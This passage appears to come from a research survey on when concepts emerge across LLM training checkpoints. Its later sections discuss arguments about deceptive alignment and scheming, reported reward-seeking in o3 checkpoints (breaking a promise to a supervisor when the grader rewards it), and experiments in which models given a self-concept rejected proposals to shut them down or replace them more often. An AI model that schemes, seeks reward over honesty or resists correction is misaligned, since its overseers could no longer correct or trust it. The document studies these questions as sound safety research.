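Xun's edits were probably very small compared with the activations. The reported effects are for an edit of length 1, and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that activations in Pythia and GPT-J were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as in Llama at the layers it examined. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth-probe edits of up to length 40 had no consistent effect. The longest was 8.6% of the median activation length, so an edit of length 1 in that model would have been about 0.2%. The persona edits in Olmo 3 were 30% to 50% of the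 activation length.

The random edits in Pythia support this explanation. Their typical effect on the answer score ranged from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. A 0.033 change in the gap between two logits changes the odds between those tokens by only about 3%. Edits along the probe directions never changed the score by more than 0.016. That is less than the typical random effect in the 12B model, so the two detectable effects there are hard to interpret.

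Xun rejects this objection because stronger edits did not help either and the random edits had the same length. Matching the lengths makes the comparison fair at a given strength, but it doesn't show what a much larger edit would do. The stronger edits would answer the objection only if some were large relative to the activations, and the paper doesn't report that ratio.

The edit was sometimes large, however, compared with the activation's typical component along the probe direction. In the 12B model at step 1,000, that component was only 0.038, so an edit of length 1 was 26 times as large. The answers should have changed noticeably if later layers had been relying on the component, so the null result supports Xun's view that the early model ignored the direction. By the end of training, the component had grown to 2.16 and the same edit was less than half its size, which makes the late null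 results weaker evidence than the early ones.

Larger edits can change behaviour without being specific to the concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared task vectors with other directions of equal length. In Llama, the correct task vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others at most 0.09. In Qwen, the correct task vector had an effect of 0.54, but three vectors chosen for comparison had larger effects, between 0.61 and 0.67. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18.

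#### One answer token or free text

A small change in token probabilities has many chances to show in free text. If steering raises the probability of a cruel word from 1% to 3% at each token, the chance of at least one such word in 64 tokens rises from 47% to 86%. Early words also influence later ones. In an example from *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering only the last token of the prompt made Olmo 3 7B begin its reply with "Sorry", and it continued to refuse without further steering.

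A trait can also be expressed in many ways, while Xun's answer score rises only if one token gains on its strongest competitor. This difference probably matters less than the size of the edit. The repairs in Pythia show that single-token answers can be steered, and the answer score should reflect changes too small to alter any word in a text.

#### The model family and the concept

Both Pythia studies tested Pythia-6.9B at step 8,000. Ravulapalli and Chadha repaired 46% of its errors by pushing toward the correct answer, compared with 3% for a random direction, while Xun found no detectable effect (Z = +0.80). Model family can't explain this difference. It is also unlikely to explain the conflict with the Olmo 3 results, because Xun's result also held on OLMo 2.

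The two Pythia studies also chose their steering directions differently. Ravulapalli and Chadha chose a separate direction for each wrong answer, using the correct answer as a guide, while Xun used one direction for a whole set of prompts. Some concepts are also easier to steer than others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which many behaviours were hard to steer at every layer and strength, and some changed in the opposite way to the one intended, as Xun's answer scores did early in training.

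The size of the edit is the best-supported explanation for the late null results, but no experiment has varied it alone. One test would be to rerun Xun's tasks from step 8,000 with edits half as long as the activations, once along the probe direction and once along the difference of means. This would separate the effect of the edit's size from the effect of its direction.

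## Putting onset times from different studies on one scale

Studies report onset times in training steps, tokens or share of training completed, and which of two concepts seems to come first can depend on the unit. The onsets of truth in Pythia-6.9B and the evil persona vector in Olmo 3 7B are convenient to compare because the two models are about the same size.

The number of tokens in a training step is the number of text sequences in the step times the length of each sequence. Pythia's steps contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Walsh and colleagues used 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens for OLMo 2 1B, which gives the same total. Ettinger and colleagues used about twice as many tokens per step for Olmo 3 7B and about four times as many for Olmo 3 32B. By step 3,000, Pythia has therefore trained on 6.3 billion tokens, Olmo 3 7B on 12.6 billion and Olmo 3 32B on 25.2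 billion.

### Truth and evil in tokens and in shares of training

The onset times given below for truth come from Ravfogel and colleagues' probe scores for Pythia-6.9B, and the onset time for the evil trait comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues' steering tests.

| Onset | Last checkpoint before it | First checkpoint after it | Share of training by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, AUROC of 0.6 | 6.3B tokens | 10.5B tokens | 3.5% |
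| Truth probe, AUROC of 0.7 | 21.0B | 41.9B | 14% |
| Truth probe, AUROC of 0.8 | 83.9B | 125.8B | 42% |
| Evil persona vector | 8.4B | 12.6B | 0.21% |

If onset is measured in tokens, truth comes first at a threshold of 0.6 and second at 0.7 or 0.8. It comes second at all three thresholds when onset is measured as a share of training, but the shares differ mainly because Olmo 3 7B trained on about 20 times as much text as Pythia. If Pythia had been trained on 5.93 trillion tokens and truth had still passed 0.6 after 10.5 billion, its share would have been 0.18% and it would have come first.

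A share also depends on which total a paper uses. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and 50 billion of training on long documents, for a total of 6.08 trillion. The evil vector's onset, at 12.6 billion tokens, rounds to 0.21% of either the pretraining total or the full total. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give 0.22%, probably because they rounded 12.6 billion up to 13 billion before dividing. The 32B model needs a different total, since its developers planned the same 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining but stopped at 5.5 trillion.

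These onset times depend on how long the score must stay above the threshold, as well as on the threshold itself. The truth probe reached 0.802 at step 60,000 (126 billion tokens), but fell to 0.799 at step 80,000 and dipped again to 0.783 at step 130,000. If an onset requires two consecutive checkpoints above 0.8, it moves to 210 billion tokens. If the score has to stay above 0.8 for the rest of training, the onset is the final checkpoint, at 300 billion.

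A relative threshold, such as halfway between chance and the final score, removes the need to choose a number. For truth, that halfway point is 0.666, which the probe barely reached at step 10,000, or 21 billion tokens. But this onset time depends on when training stopped, because a longer run with a higher final score would have a higher halfway point.

### Why neither order is reliable

Even with fixed thresholds, we only know that each onset fell between two checkpoints. Truth passed 0.6 between 6.3 and 10.5 billion tokens, and the evil vector began to work between 8.4 and 12.6 billion. If every point within each gap were equally likely, the chance that evil came first would be one in eight. The real chance is probably higher, because the persona method, unlike a truth probe, can't detect a direction until the model can write text that expresses the trait.

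More frequent checkpoints would narrow these gaps. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, the user teys7007 retrained a small Pythia model and saved it every 50 steps through an early transition in which it did worse than chance on a test of which of two people a sentence refers to. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, which falls between the public checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart.

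At thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, the onset intervals for truth and evil don't overlap. But truth's onset is when a probe reaches a certain AUROC, and evil's is when steering has a statistically significant effect on generated text. These measures have no common scale, so an AUROC of 0.7 can't be equated with a ten-point gain in an evil score.

Word cues may also give evil an earlier measured onset, because the cruel and kind passages that the persona method compares contain different words. Vocabulary alone did not help the truth probe on the untrained network. The persona method has no equivalent check, since an untrained network can't write the passages.

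The models also trained on different text, in which facts and villains could appear at different frequencies. The work on factual relations suggests that such differences can shift an onset considerably. The training schedules differed too, so the same number of tokens can represent different amounts of learning. Developers usually raise the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, gradually at the start of training. This took roughly 4 billion tokens in Pythia and 8.4 billion tokens, or 2,000 steps, in Olmo 3 7B. Olmo's first working evil vector therefore comes from the first available checkpoint after the learning rate peaked.

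### Pythia-2.8B checkpoints with the wrong weights

A checkpoint's label can also be wrong. Xun computed a hash (a short code derived from a file's contents) for every file in the Pythia study. Two files with the same hash almost certainly contain the same data, so Xun required every checkpoint in a series to have a different hash. The standard version of Pythia-2.8B failed this test because files labelled as different steps held identical weights. Comparing file sizes or loading the files would not have revealed the duplicates, because all checkpoints of a model have the same number of weights, and so the same file size, and a duplicate loads without an error.

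*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (2026) traces the fault through successive uploads. Pythia's developers trained each model size twice, once on the standard text and once on the same text with duplicate documents removed. In one upload of the standard 2.8B model, every checkpoint has the same weights, which are nearly identical to the final weights of the deduplicated model. In a later upload, the single-file copies still have this fault. The copies split into several files change from step to step, but they contain the deduplicated model's weights from the same step. The weights a researcher gets therefore depend on which file format the software loads.

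The single-file copies would make every concept appear as readable at step 0 as at the end of training. They would also invalidate the untrained-network control, because the "untrained" model would score as well as the finished one, and a researcher might conclude that the probe was only detecting word cues. If only some early checkpoints were duplicates, the curve would be flat and then jump at the first correct file, which could look like a sudden change in the model.

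The split copies are harder to catch because they produce a plausible curve and their hashes all differ. A researcher would have to compare the files with the other model's as well to find the error.

Duplicate checkpoints also make a trend seem to rest on more evidence than it does, so Ravulapalli and Chadha counted only checkpoints with distinct weights, which left between 7 and 14 in each model they kept. Missing checkpoints are a smaller problem. The user report *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing* lists several from Pythia-12B, including three in a row from step 49,000 to step 51,000. The developers later uploaded them.

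### How much training runs differ by chance

The truth dates come from one run of Pythia-6.9B and the evil date from one run of Olmo 3 7B. Another run of the same model would start from different random weights and process the text in a different order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. To measure the seed's effect, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each in *PolyPythias* (2025). With the original runs, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints.

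Probe scores for seven properties of text, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, began to improve at around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and mostly levelled off by step 10,000 (21 billion). The curves were similar across seeds.

They also looked for phases of training in the weights. They calculated summary statistics for each checkpoint, such as the overall size of the weights, and fitted a statistical model that sorts the checkpoints into five phases. The table shows the average time of the first and last phase changes across seeds, with the standard deviation.

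| Parameters | First change of phase | Last change of phase |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 10B ± 1.5B tokens | 226B ± 6B tokens |
| 31M | 15B ± 1.5B | 218B ± 4B |
| 70M | 13B ± 1.3B | 197B ± 5B |
| 160M | 4B ± 0 | 210B ± 3B |
| 410M | 38B ± 47B | 239B ± 10B |

The figures for the 410-million-parameter models exclude two of the ten runs, both of which had a spike in training loss and a drop in performance. Across the other eight runs, the time of the first change still varied by more than its average.

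These are changes in weight statistics, so they suggest a scale for the variation in truth and persona onsets but don't measure it. If each onset had a standard deviation of 1.5 billion tokens, the difference between two onsets from separate runs would have a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 billion. That equals the gap between truth at a threshold of 0.6 and the evil vector. If each onset's standard deviation were 47 billion tokens, the difference would have a standard deviation of 66 billion, more than twice the gap when the truth threshold is 0.7.

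Runs with similar average scores can also answer individual questions differently. On two sets of science questions, models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately by the end of training (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If they also learn individual facts at different times, a truth onset based on a small set of facts would vary more between runs than the average accuracy suggests.

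The measured onset also varies with the probe's own data. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, splitting the compositional moral sentences differently moved their onset by 3,000 steps, or 6.3 billion tokens, within a single training run.

### A study that could order two concepts

With the PolyPythias checkpoints, researchers could try to order two concepts without training any new models. They would measure both concepts in each of the ten runs of one size. If a run learns everything slowly, both onsets come late, and much of the delay cancels out in the difference. For each run, that difference is

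D = log₁₀(onset of A in tokens) − log₁₀(onset of B in tokens)

A value of 0.3 means that A took about twice as many tokens as B. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is

average of D ± t · (standard deviation of D) / √n

where n is the number of runs and t is a constant that depends on n. Suppose that D averages 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten runs, the interval goes from 0.01 to 0.29, so A probably comes later. With five runs it goes from −0.10 to 0.40, and the order is unknown. Researchers should also repeat the calculation with the earliest and latest dates that the checkpoint gaps allow, and claim an order only if it holds in both cases.

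Ravulapalli and Chadha calculated an interval of this kind for a single run of Pythia-1.4B. They compared when a probe could first identify a fact stated in the prompt with when the model could first give it as an answer. The estimated lag was 0.061, with an interval from −0.100 to 0.212, so the model could have started giving the answer after anywhere from 21% fewer tokens than the probe needed to 63% more. The probe already did better than chance at the first checkpoint they used, so its true onset could be earlier. A new study should include checkpoints from before either concept is readable.

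The test sentences matter as much as the number of runs. A classifier that only counts words should do equally well on both datasets, ideally no better than chance. Otherwise the concept with more obvious vocabulary is likely to become readable first, as moral words did in OLMo 2. Both datasets also need the same number of examples, written in advance so that neither onset depends on the model's fluency. Researchers should measure onset with a transfer test on kinds of sentence that the probe did not train on. Ideally they would also choose concepts about equally common in the training text, which they can check because Pythia's data are public.

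At every checkpoint, researchers would refit each probe many times with shuffled labels to see how high it can score by chance. The step-0 checkpoint of each run would show how well the probes do on random weights. Probing for an unrelated concept, such as verb tense, would help distinguish the learning of one concept from a change that affects the whole model. Researchers would fix the range of onset thresholds in advance and report an order of onsets only if it held across that range. To find when each direction starts to affect output, they would need to measure a separate steering onset, using each checkpoint's own direction and scaling the edits to that checkpoint's activations.

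The main weakness of this plan is that the PolyPythias models stop at 410 million parameters. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests, a probe for facts in the prompt never did better than guessing at that size. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probe curves for small models closely matched those for larger ones, but only up to 410 million parameters and for properties simpler than truth or character. They also mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, each trained on 210 billion tokens, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. Releasing checkpoints like these would make the study possible at a more useful size.

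### Tracking features without labels

A probe can find only the concept that its labels describe. The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues instead learn a list of features from unlabelled text. For each token, a crosscoder takes the activations x of several checkpoints c and computes one shared list of feature values f, from which it reconstructs each checkpoint's activations:

f = ReLU( sum over c of E_c · x_c + b )

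reconstruction of x_c = D_c · f + b_c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E_c and D_c are separate weight matrices for each checkpoint, and b and b_c are offsets. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so that only a few of the 16,384 features are active at a time.

Each feature has a separate column in D_c for each checkpoint, so its direction can change between checkpoints while it still counts as the same feature. This avoids a problem with comparing probe directions, which may change only because the model's internal coordinates have rotated. The column's length roughly indicates how strongly a checkpoint represents the feature. If the column is one unit long at an early checkpoint and three units long at a late one, the late checkpoint's share of the total length is 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75.

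Bayazit and colleagues also calculated each checkpoint's share of a feature's effect on the model's choice of verb form. In Pythia-1B, the effect of a feature for the word "man" nearly disappeared and then returned, with 52% of the total at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. The shares don't show how large an effect is, so a feature with a tiny effect at only one checkpoint would have a share of 100% there.

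A crosscoder could help date the onset of the evil vector, which is uncertain. Researchers could train one on checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from 8.4 billion tokens, 12.6 billion tokens and the end of pretraining, then look for features that respond to cruelty in ordinary text. If such a feature were already strong at 8.4 billion tokens, the concept would have formed before the model could write a convincing villain. They would still need labelled examples to identify the feature, and the same controls to check that it responds to more than particular words.

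Bayazit and colleagues used the method only to study grammar, in models of about a billion parameters, and compared only two or three checkpoints at a time. A trait such as cruelty might be spread over many features that develop differently during training.

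## What the order of representations says about self-knowledge and values

Even if researchers showed which of two concepts becomes readable first, the result might not be relevant to scheming, because the argument about order is about a model's goals and the knowledge it acts on.

### How a model could keep the wrong goal

Hubinger (2022) sets out the argument step by step in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, using "deceptive alignment" to mean scheming. The argument starts with a model that has learned proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a gold coin that was always at the right edge of the screen, and the agent learned to run right. If the trainers then move the coin around, running right earns less reward, so training tends to change the proxy.

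If training makes the model's proxy goal match what the trainers want before the model learns that it is in training, deception wouldn't improve its performance. If the model learns this first, its concept of what the trainers want is more accurate than its proxy goal. Training can then improve performance by replacing the proxy with a pointer to that concept, or by keeping the proxy and removing its time limit. In the second case, a model with the goal of collecting coins now has the goal of collecting them over all time. This gives it a reason to do whatever training rewards, since it has to get through training unchanged to collect more coins later. Its performance then no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so training no longer corrects that goal.

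Hubinger thinks removing the time limit is the easier change, because a pointer can be slightly wrong. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will keep following it even if it isn't its mother. A deceptive model would immediately use any new information about what the trainers want. Hubinger also expects understanding to come before good proxies, because most early improvement comes from learning how the world works. Pretraining mostly teaches this, and it takes far more computation than later training.

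The order in which representations emerge matters only if early differences between training runs persist. Hubinger notes that copies of the language model BERT sometimes generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data, but that a network learning arithmetic can behave erratically for a long time and still settle on the exact solution. Hubinger leaned slightly toward the view that training converges regardless of its path. In that case, the argument for deception rests on simplicity, because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, while an aligned model has to encode the right one. This version of the argument doesn't depend on when representations emerge.

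### Objections and replies

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) adds a kind of model that Hubinger's comparison doesn't list separately. It understands training, but its only goal is reward within the current episode, the period whose consequences affect its training. Such a model could behave badly, but it would have less reason than a schemer to hide it. If developers created an episode that rewarded dishonesty and the model detected this, it would be dishonest, while a schemer might not be because its goal extends beyond the episode.

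Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* questions whether training could remove a goal's time limit. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, changes the weights in tiny steps and favours only steps that improve performance. Caring about a slightly longer period may bring no benefit if the model still can't escape modification in that time. Carlsmith compares this to the way no tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't think this rules the change out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a space with so many dimensions are unreliable.

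Carlsmith also gives a practical reason to shape goals before a model understands its training. Developers can offer it a choice between some coins now and more coins later, then train against the choice to wait. Once it understands training, a model that wants coins over all time might take the coins now to avoid correction. Carlsmith lists several obstacles to using this earlier period:

- Developers may not think of every bad goal that they need to test for.
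- They may not know when the model begins to understand its situation.
- A pretrained model may be close to that point already, because it knows a lot about machine learning and lacks only the knowledge that this applies to itself.
- A long-term goal could still form afterwards.

Pretraining can also support a more optimistic conclusion, because a language model already has concepts of following instructions and respecting ethical limits when post-training starts. Training may only have to connect its behaviour to them. If the model pursues a slightly wrong concept of the intended goal, it has no separate goal to hide. Its mistakes lower its reward, and correcting them improves its understanding and its goal together. Deception would require a separate long-term goal, which pretraining does little to encourage, since it never rewards a worse prediction now for the sake of a better one later.

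Hubinger agrees that pretraining alone probably won't produce deception, and also assumes that a deceptive model fully understands what its trainers want. The two sides disagree about which concepts later training connects to behaviour. Both assume that the model has the relevant concepts, so the early appearance of moral content in OLMo 2 can't show which side is right.

### What is missing between a probe and a goal

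The table compares what the argument requires with the closest evidence from checkpoints.

| Requirement | Closest evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model understands the intended goal | Probes for moral and harmful content | Whether it distinguishes what its trainers want from what people generally approve of |
| A goal guides its choices | Persona vectors and trait scores without steering | Whether a trait shown by a fictional character also guides the model's own choices |
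| It knows that it is itself in training | Statements about being an AI, and remarks that a prompt may be a test | Whether it uses this knowledge when it doesn't mention it |
| Its goal extends beyond the episode | None of the checkpoint studies | Whether any such goal exists, and when it forms |

Carlsmith's argument concerns a period in which developers can penalize bad goals, but ordinary pretraining rewards accurate predictions of cruel characters as much as of kind ones. If, for example, a model's values became readable after 10 billion tokens and its self-knowledge after a trillion, developers could not correct its goals during the 990 billion tokens in between unless they changed the text. The argument therefore depends more on whether self-knowledge exists before post-training than on whether it appears after values during pretraining.

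The timing of representations arguably can't settle the question at all. Two training runs could have identical probe results throughout pretraining, yet post-training could make the model's choices depend on honesty first in one run and on knowledge of being in training first in the other. Under Hubinger's argument, the second run would have a greater risk of deception, even though the pretraining probe results are the same.

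Sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B shows how far apart a representation and a behaviour can be. Its sycophancy vector worked after 12.6 billion tokens. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured whether the model gives in to pressure, using 741 checkpoints from 30 series of models. They presented a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and inserted a verdict as the assistant's first answer. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Their measure is

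yielding = P(verdict changes after disagreement) − P(verdict changes after a neutral remark)

The subtraction is necessary because models often change the verdict without any pressure. At the end of pretraining proper, Olmo 3 7B did so 46% of the time.

At that point, its yielding score was 0.24. It rose to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. This rise came after about 470 times as much training text as the first working sycophancy vector. The two studies measure different behaviours, a character flattering people and an assistant abandoning a verdict, and some yielding was present before midtraining. Still, the early vector did not indicate when yielding would become common.

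The timing also varied between models. Apertus 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after SFT. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint. Huang and Cai conclude that the amount of yielding depends on the training data and usually precedes post-training.

### Values as part of a character

According to the persona selection model, it may be a mistake to ask whether a language model acquires self-knowledge or values first. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use "the Assistant" to mean the character that post-training selects and refines. A character comes with both a self-description and values. A base model can produce many combinations of the two, none of which is its own by default. Early persona vectors would then show when some parts of a character became available, which could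 be long before the Assistant had a settled character.

The best evidence for this account comes from how models generalize. Training on insecure code does not cause emergent misalignment if the training prompts ask for such code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, but only unrequested insecure code implies that its writer is malicious or careless. Training on statements about a character can also change a model's behaviour without any examples of that behaviour. After researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, the model answered in German when told to be Pangolin.

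The Assistant's character may come partly from stories about AI. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They consider it very unlikely that post-training taught the model this goal. The persona selection model doesn't rule out scheming, because pretraining text also contains characters who scheme.

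Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of such text directly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary data, and the second on data with most discussion of AI removed. For the third, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, and for the fourth, documents about AI systems that behave well. These additions made up about 1% of the training text. The base models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in scenarios addressed to an AI assistant.

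| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with related synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% looks more like a weak preference than a strong tendency to misbehave. The drop to 9% is much more informative, especially because a similar drop occurred on questions that had no matching documents. The difference also largely persisted after post-training. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time.

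Extra stories of misaligned AI had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, an early representation of misbehaviour could sometimes help developers remove the misbehaviour.

The Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't writing, so some of a model's behaviour is hard to attribute to the Assistant's character alone. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. In one version, where heads meant the harmless task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it consistently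 favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. The possibilities range from a network that only simulates characters and has no goals of its own to one that plays the Assistant to pursue its own goals. They think more post-training could make the persona selection model less accurate. They also warn that features kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of the persona selection model.

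### Values that form during post-training

Another possibility is that post-training forms much of the self and its values together. Olmo models' values changed during post-training, as did their recognition of generated text and detection of injected thoughts. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They could partly predict the changes during DPO from the training data alone, by measuring how far the differences in activations on the DPO examples pointed along directions for various values. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

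Most of the change was a lower tendency to refuse requests. The method probably detected this simpler change instead of many separate changes in values.

*Value Drifts* (2025), by contrast, found that SFT establishes a model's values and that training on widely used preference datasets then changes them very little, because the preferred and rejected replies express similar values. Preference training did change the values when the researchers built datasets whose replies differed more in the values they expressed. Olmo's drop during DPO would be consistent with this if its preferred replies contained fewer refusals than its rejected ones. Either way, the effect of a training stage depends on its data, so it can't be a general rule that values form during SFT.

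Huang and Cai's results suggest that pretraining and post-training can each set a different aspect of the same disposition. Besides the average amount of yielding, they recorded which of 240 moral stories made each model yield most. They then tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern predicted the finished model's pattern, using

I = 1 − (prediction error with the earlier pattern) / (prediction error without it)

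Both predictions also use the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, so *I* measures only how much its response to pressure improves the prediction. A value of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means no remaining error.

For six finished models, the base model's pattern scored at most 0.15, while the model's own DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98. The best checkpoint from another model with the same base scored at most 0.44. A base model's average yielding is therefore a poor predictor of which questions its assistant will yield on. The exception was five Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, for which the base scored between 0.33 and 0.94. How much of a disposition survives from pretraining seems to depend heavily on the training that follows.

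### The rise of reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning offers a closer test of the argument about order, because a model can learn about the system that grades it and start to act on what it learns. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

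To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The conflict is essential, because a model told only that graders like a certain coding style might conclude that users like it too. The measure of reward-seeking is

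Δ = logit(rate when the grader favours the behaviour) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)].

In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
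| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The grader's preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and 68 in the late one. The average effect across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices also rose over training. The effect changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any belief the researchers gave them.

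This method helps separate knowledge from disposition because both checkpoints received the same information about the grader. The main difference is probably in how they used it, although the later checkpoint may also have absorbed it better. Knowing only when o3 first represented its grader would not reveal this change. Not every measure rose, however. On another set of tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

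Højmark and colleagues also describe related work on activations in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Linear probes could distinguish training environments that were easy to cheat in from those that weren't, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. These results are stronger evidence than an onset date alone because they connect a readable representation to behaviour in training.

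Reward-seeking isn't necessarily scheming. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect a different goal, and the method can't distinguish these motives. By Carlsmith's definition, only a model with the second motive could be a schemer. The results also come from a single run without safety training, which might have reduced the effect.

### Changing the order of training

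Self-knowledge could appear before a value without the order having any consequences. The same training text might teach both, or one might be more common in the data. To find out whether the order matters, researchers have to change it and leave everything else the same.

Tice and colleagues come closest to this with pretraining data. They still got most of the benefit when they added documents about well-behaved AI only during midtraining, the last 10% of base-model training, which counts against the idea that early training fixes a model's values. But they changed when the model saw these documents without also changing when it learned about itself.

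Experiments that give a model a self-concept show that self-knowledge can bring new values with it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* fine-tuned five models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers to the question of what "I" refers to. The dialogues stated what the model is and what would count as its end. The researchers removed any preferences, intentions or value judgments from them, then asked each model to approve or reject a maintainer's proposal that would end the thing it had learned to identify with.

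| What the model learned that it is | The proposal | Change in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Replace them and delete every copy | +45 |
| The running process | End it and start another with the same weights | +52 |
| Its model family | Retire the whole series | +27 |
| Its goal | Give it a different goal | +8 |
| Its preferences | Give it different preferences | +24 |

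Rejections fell in 14 of 20 comparisons when a proposal would end something the models had not learned to identify with, so the models didn't become more protective in general. The content of the self-concept also mattered. Models that identified with their weights approved 74% of proposals to shut them down and hand the work to an identical copy, but 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model.

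These results give some reason to doubt that self-knowledge would mostly preserve acceptable values that formed earlier. Finished assistants such as gpt-oss-120b already had values from post-training, but they still became more likely to resist a developer's changes after learning a new fact about themselves. The persona selection model would explain this as the assistants inferring how their character would act, since people in stories usually protect what they think they are. However, the assistants were only making choices in written scenarios, which doesn't show that they would resist a real shutdown.

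To test the effect of order directly, researchers could train several copies of one base checkpoint on two sets of data. One set would teach the model that it is a language model in training and how that training works. The other would train it to behave as the developers intend. Some copies would get the self-knowledge data first, some the values data first, and some a mixture, with the same total data and several random seeds for each order. Because the most recent training often has the largest effect, all copies would then go through the same final stage, including training against any bad goals that remained.

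The researchers would compare the copies' behaviour, both by default and when they appear to be unobserved. They could also use Højmark and colleagues' method to check whether good behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader. If the copies that learned about training first kept bad goals more often, that would support the argument that order matters. If all the copies ended up alike, that would suggest that training converges regardless of order, at least for models of that size. A small model might not be able to plan around its training, so the test would need a model capable of scheming.
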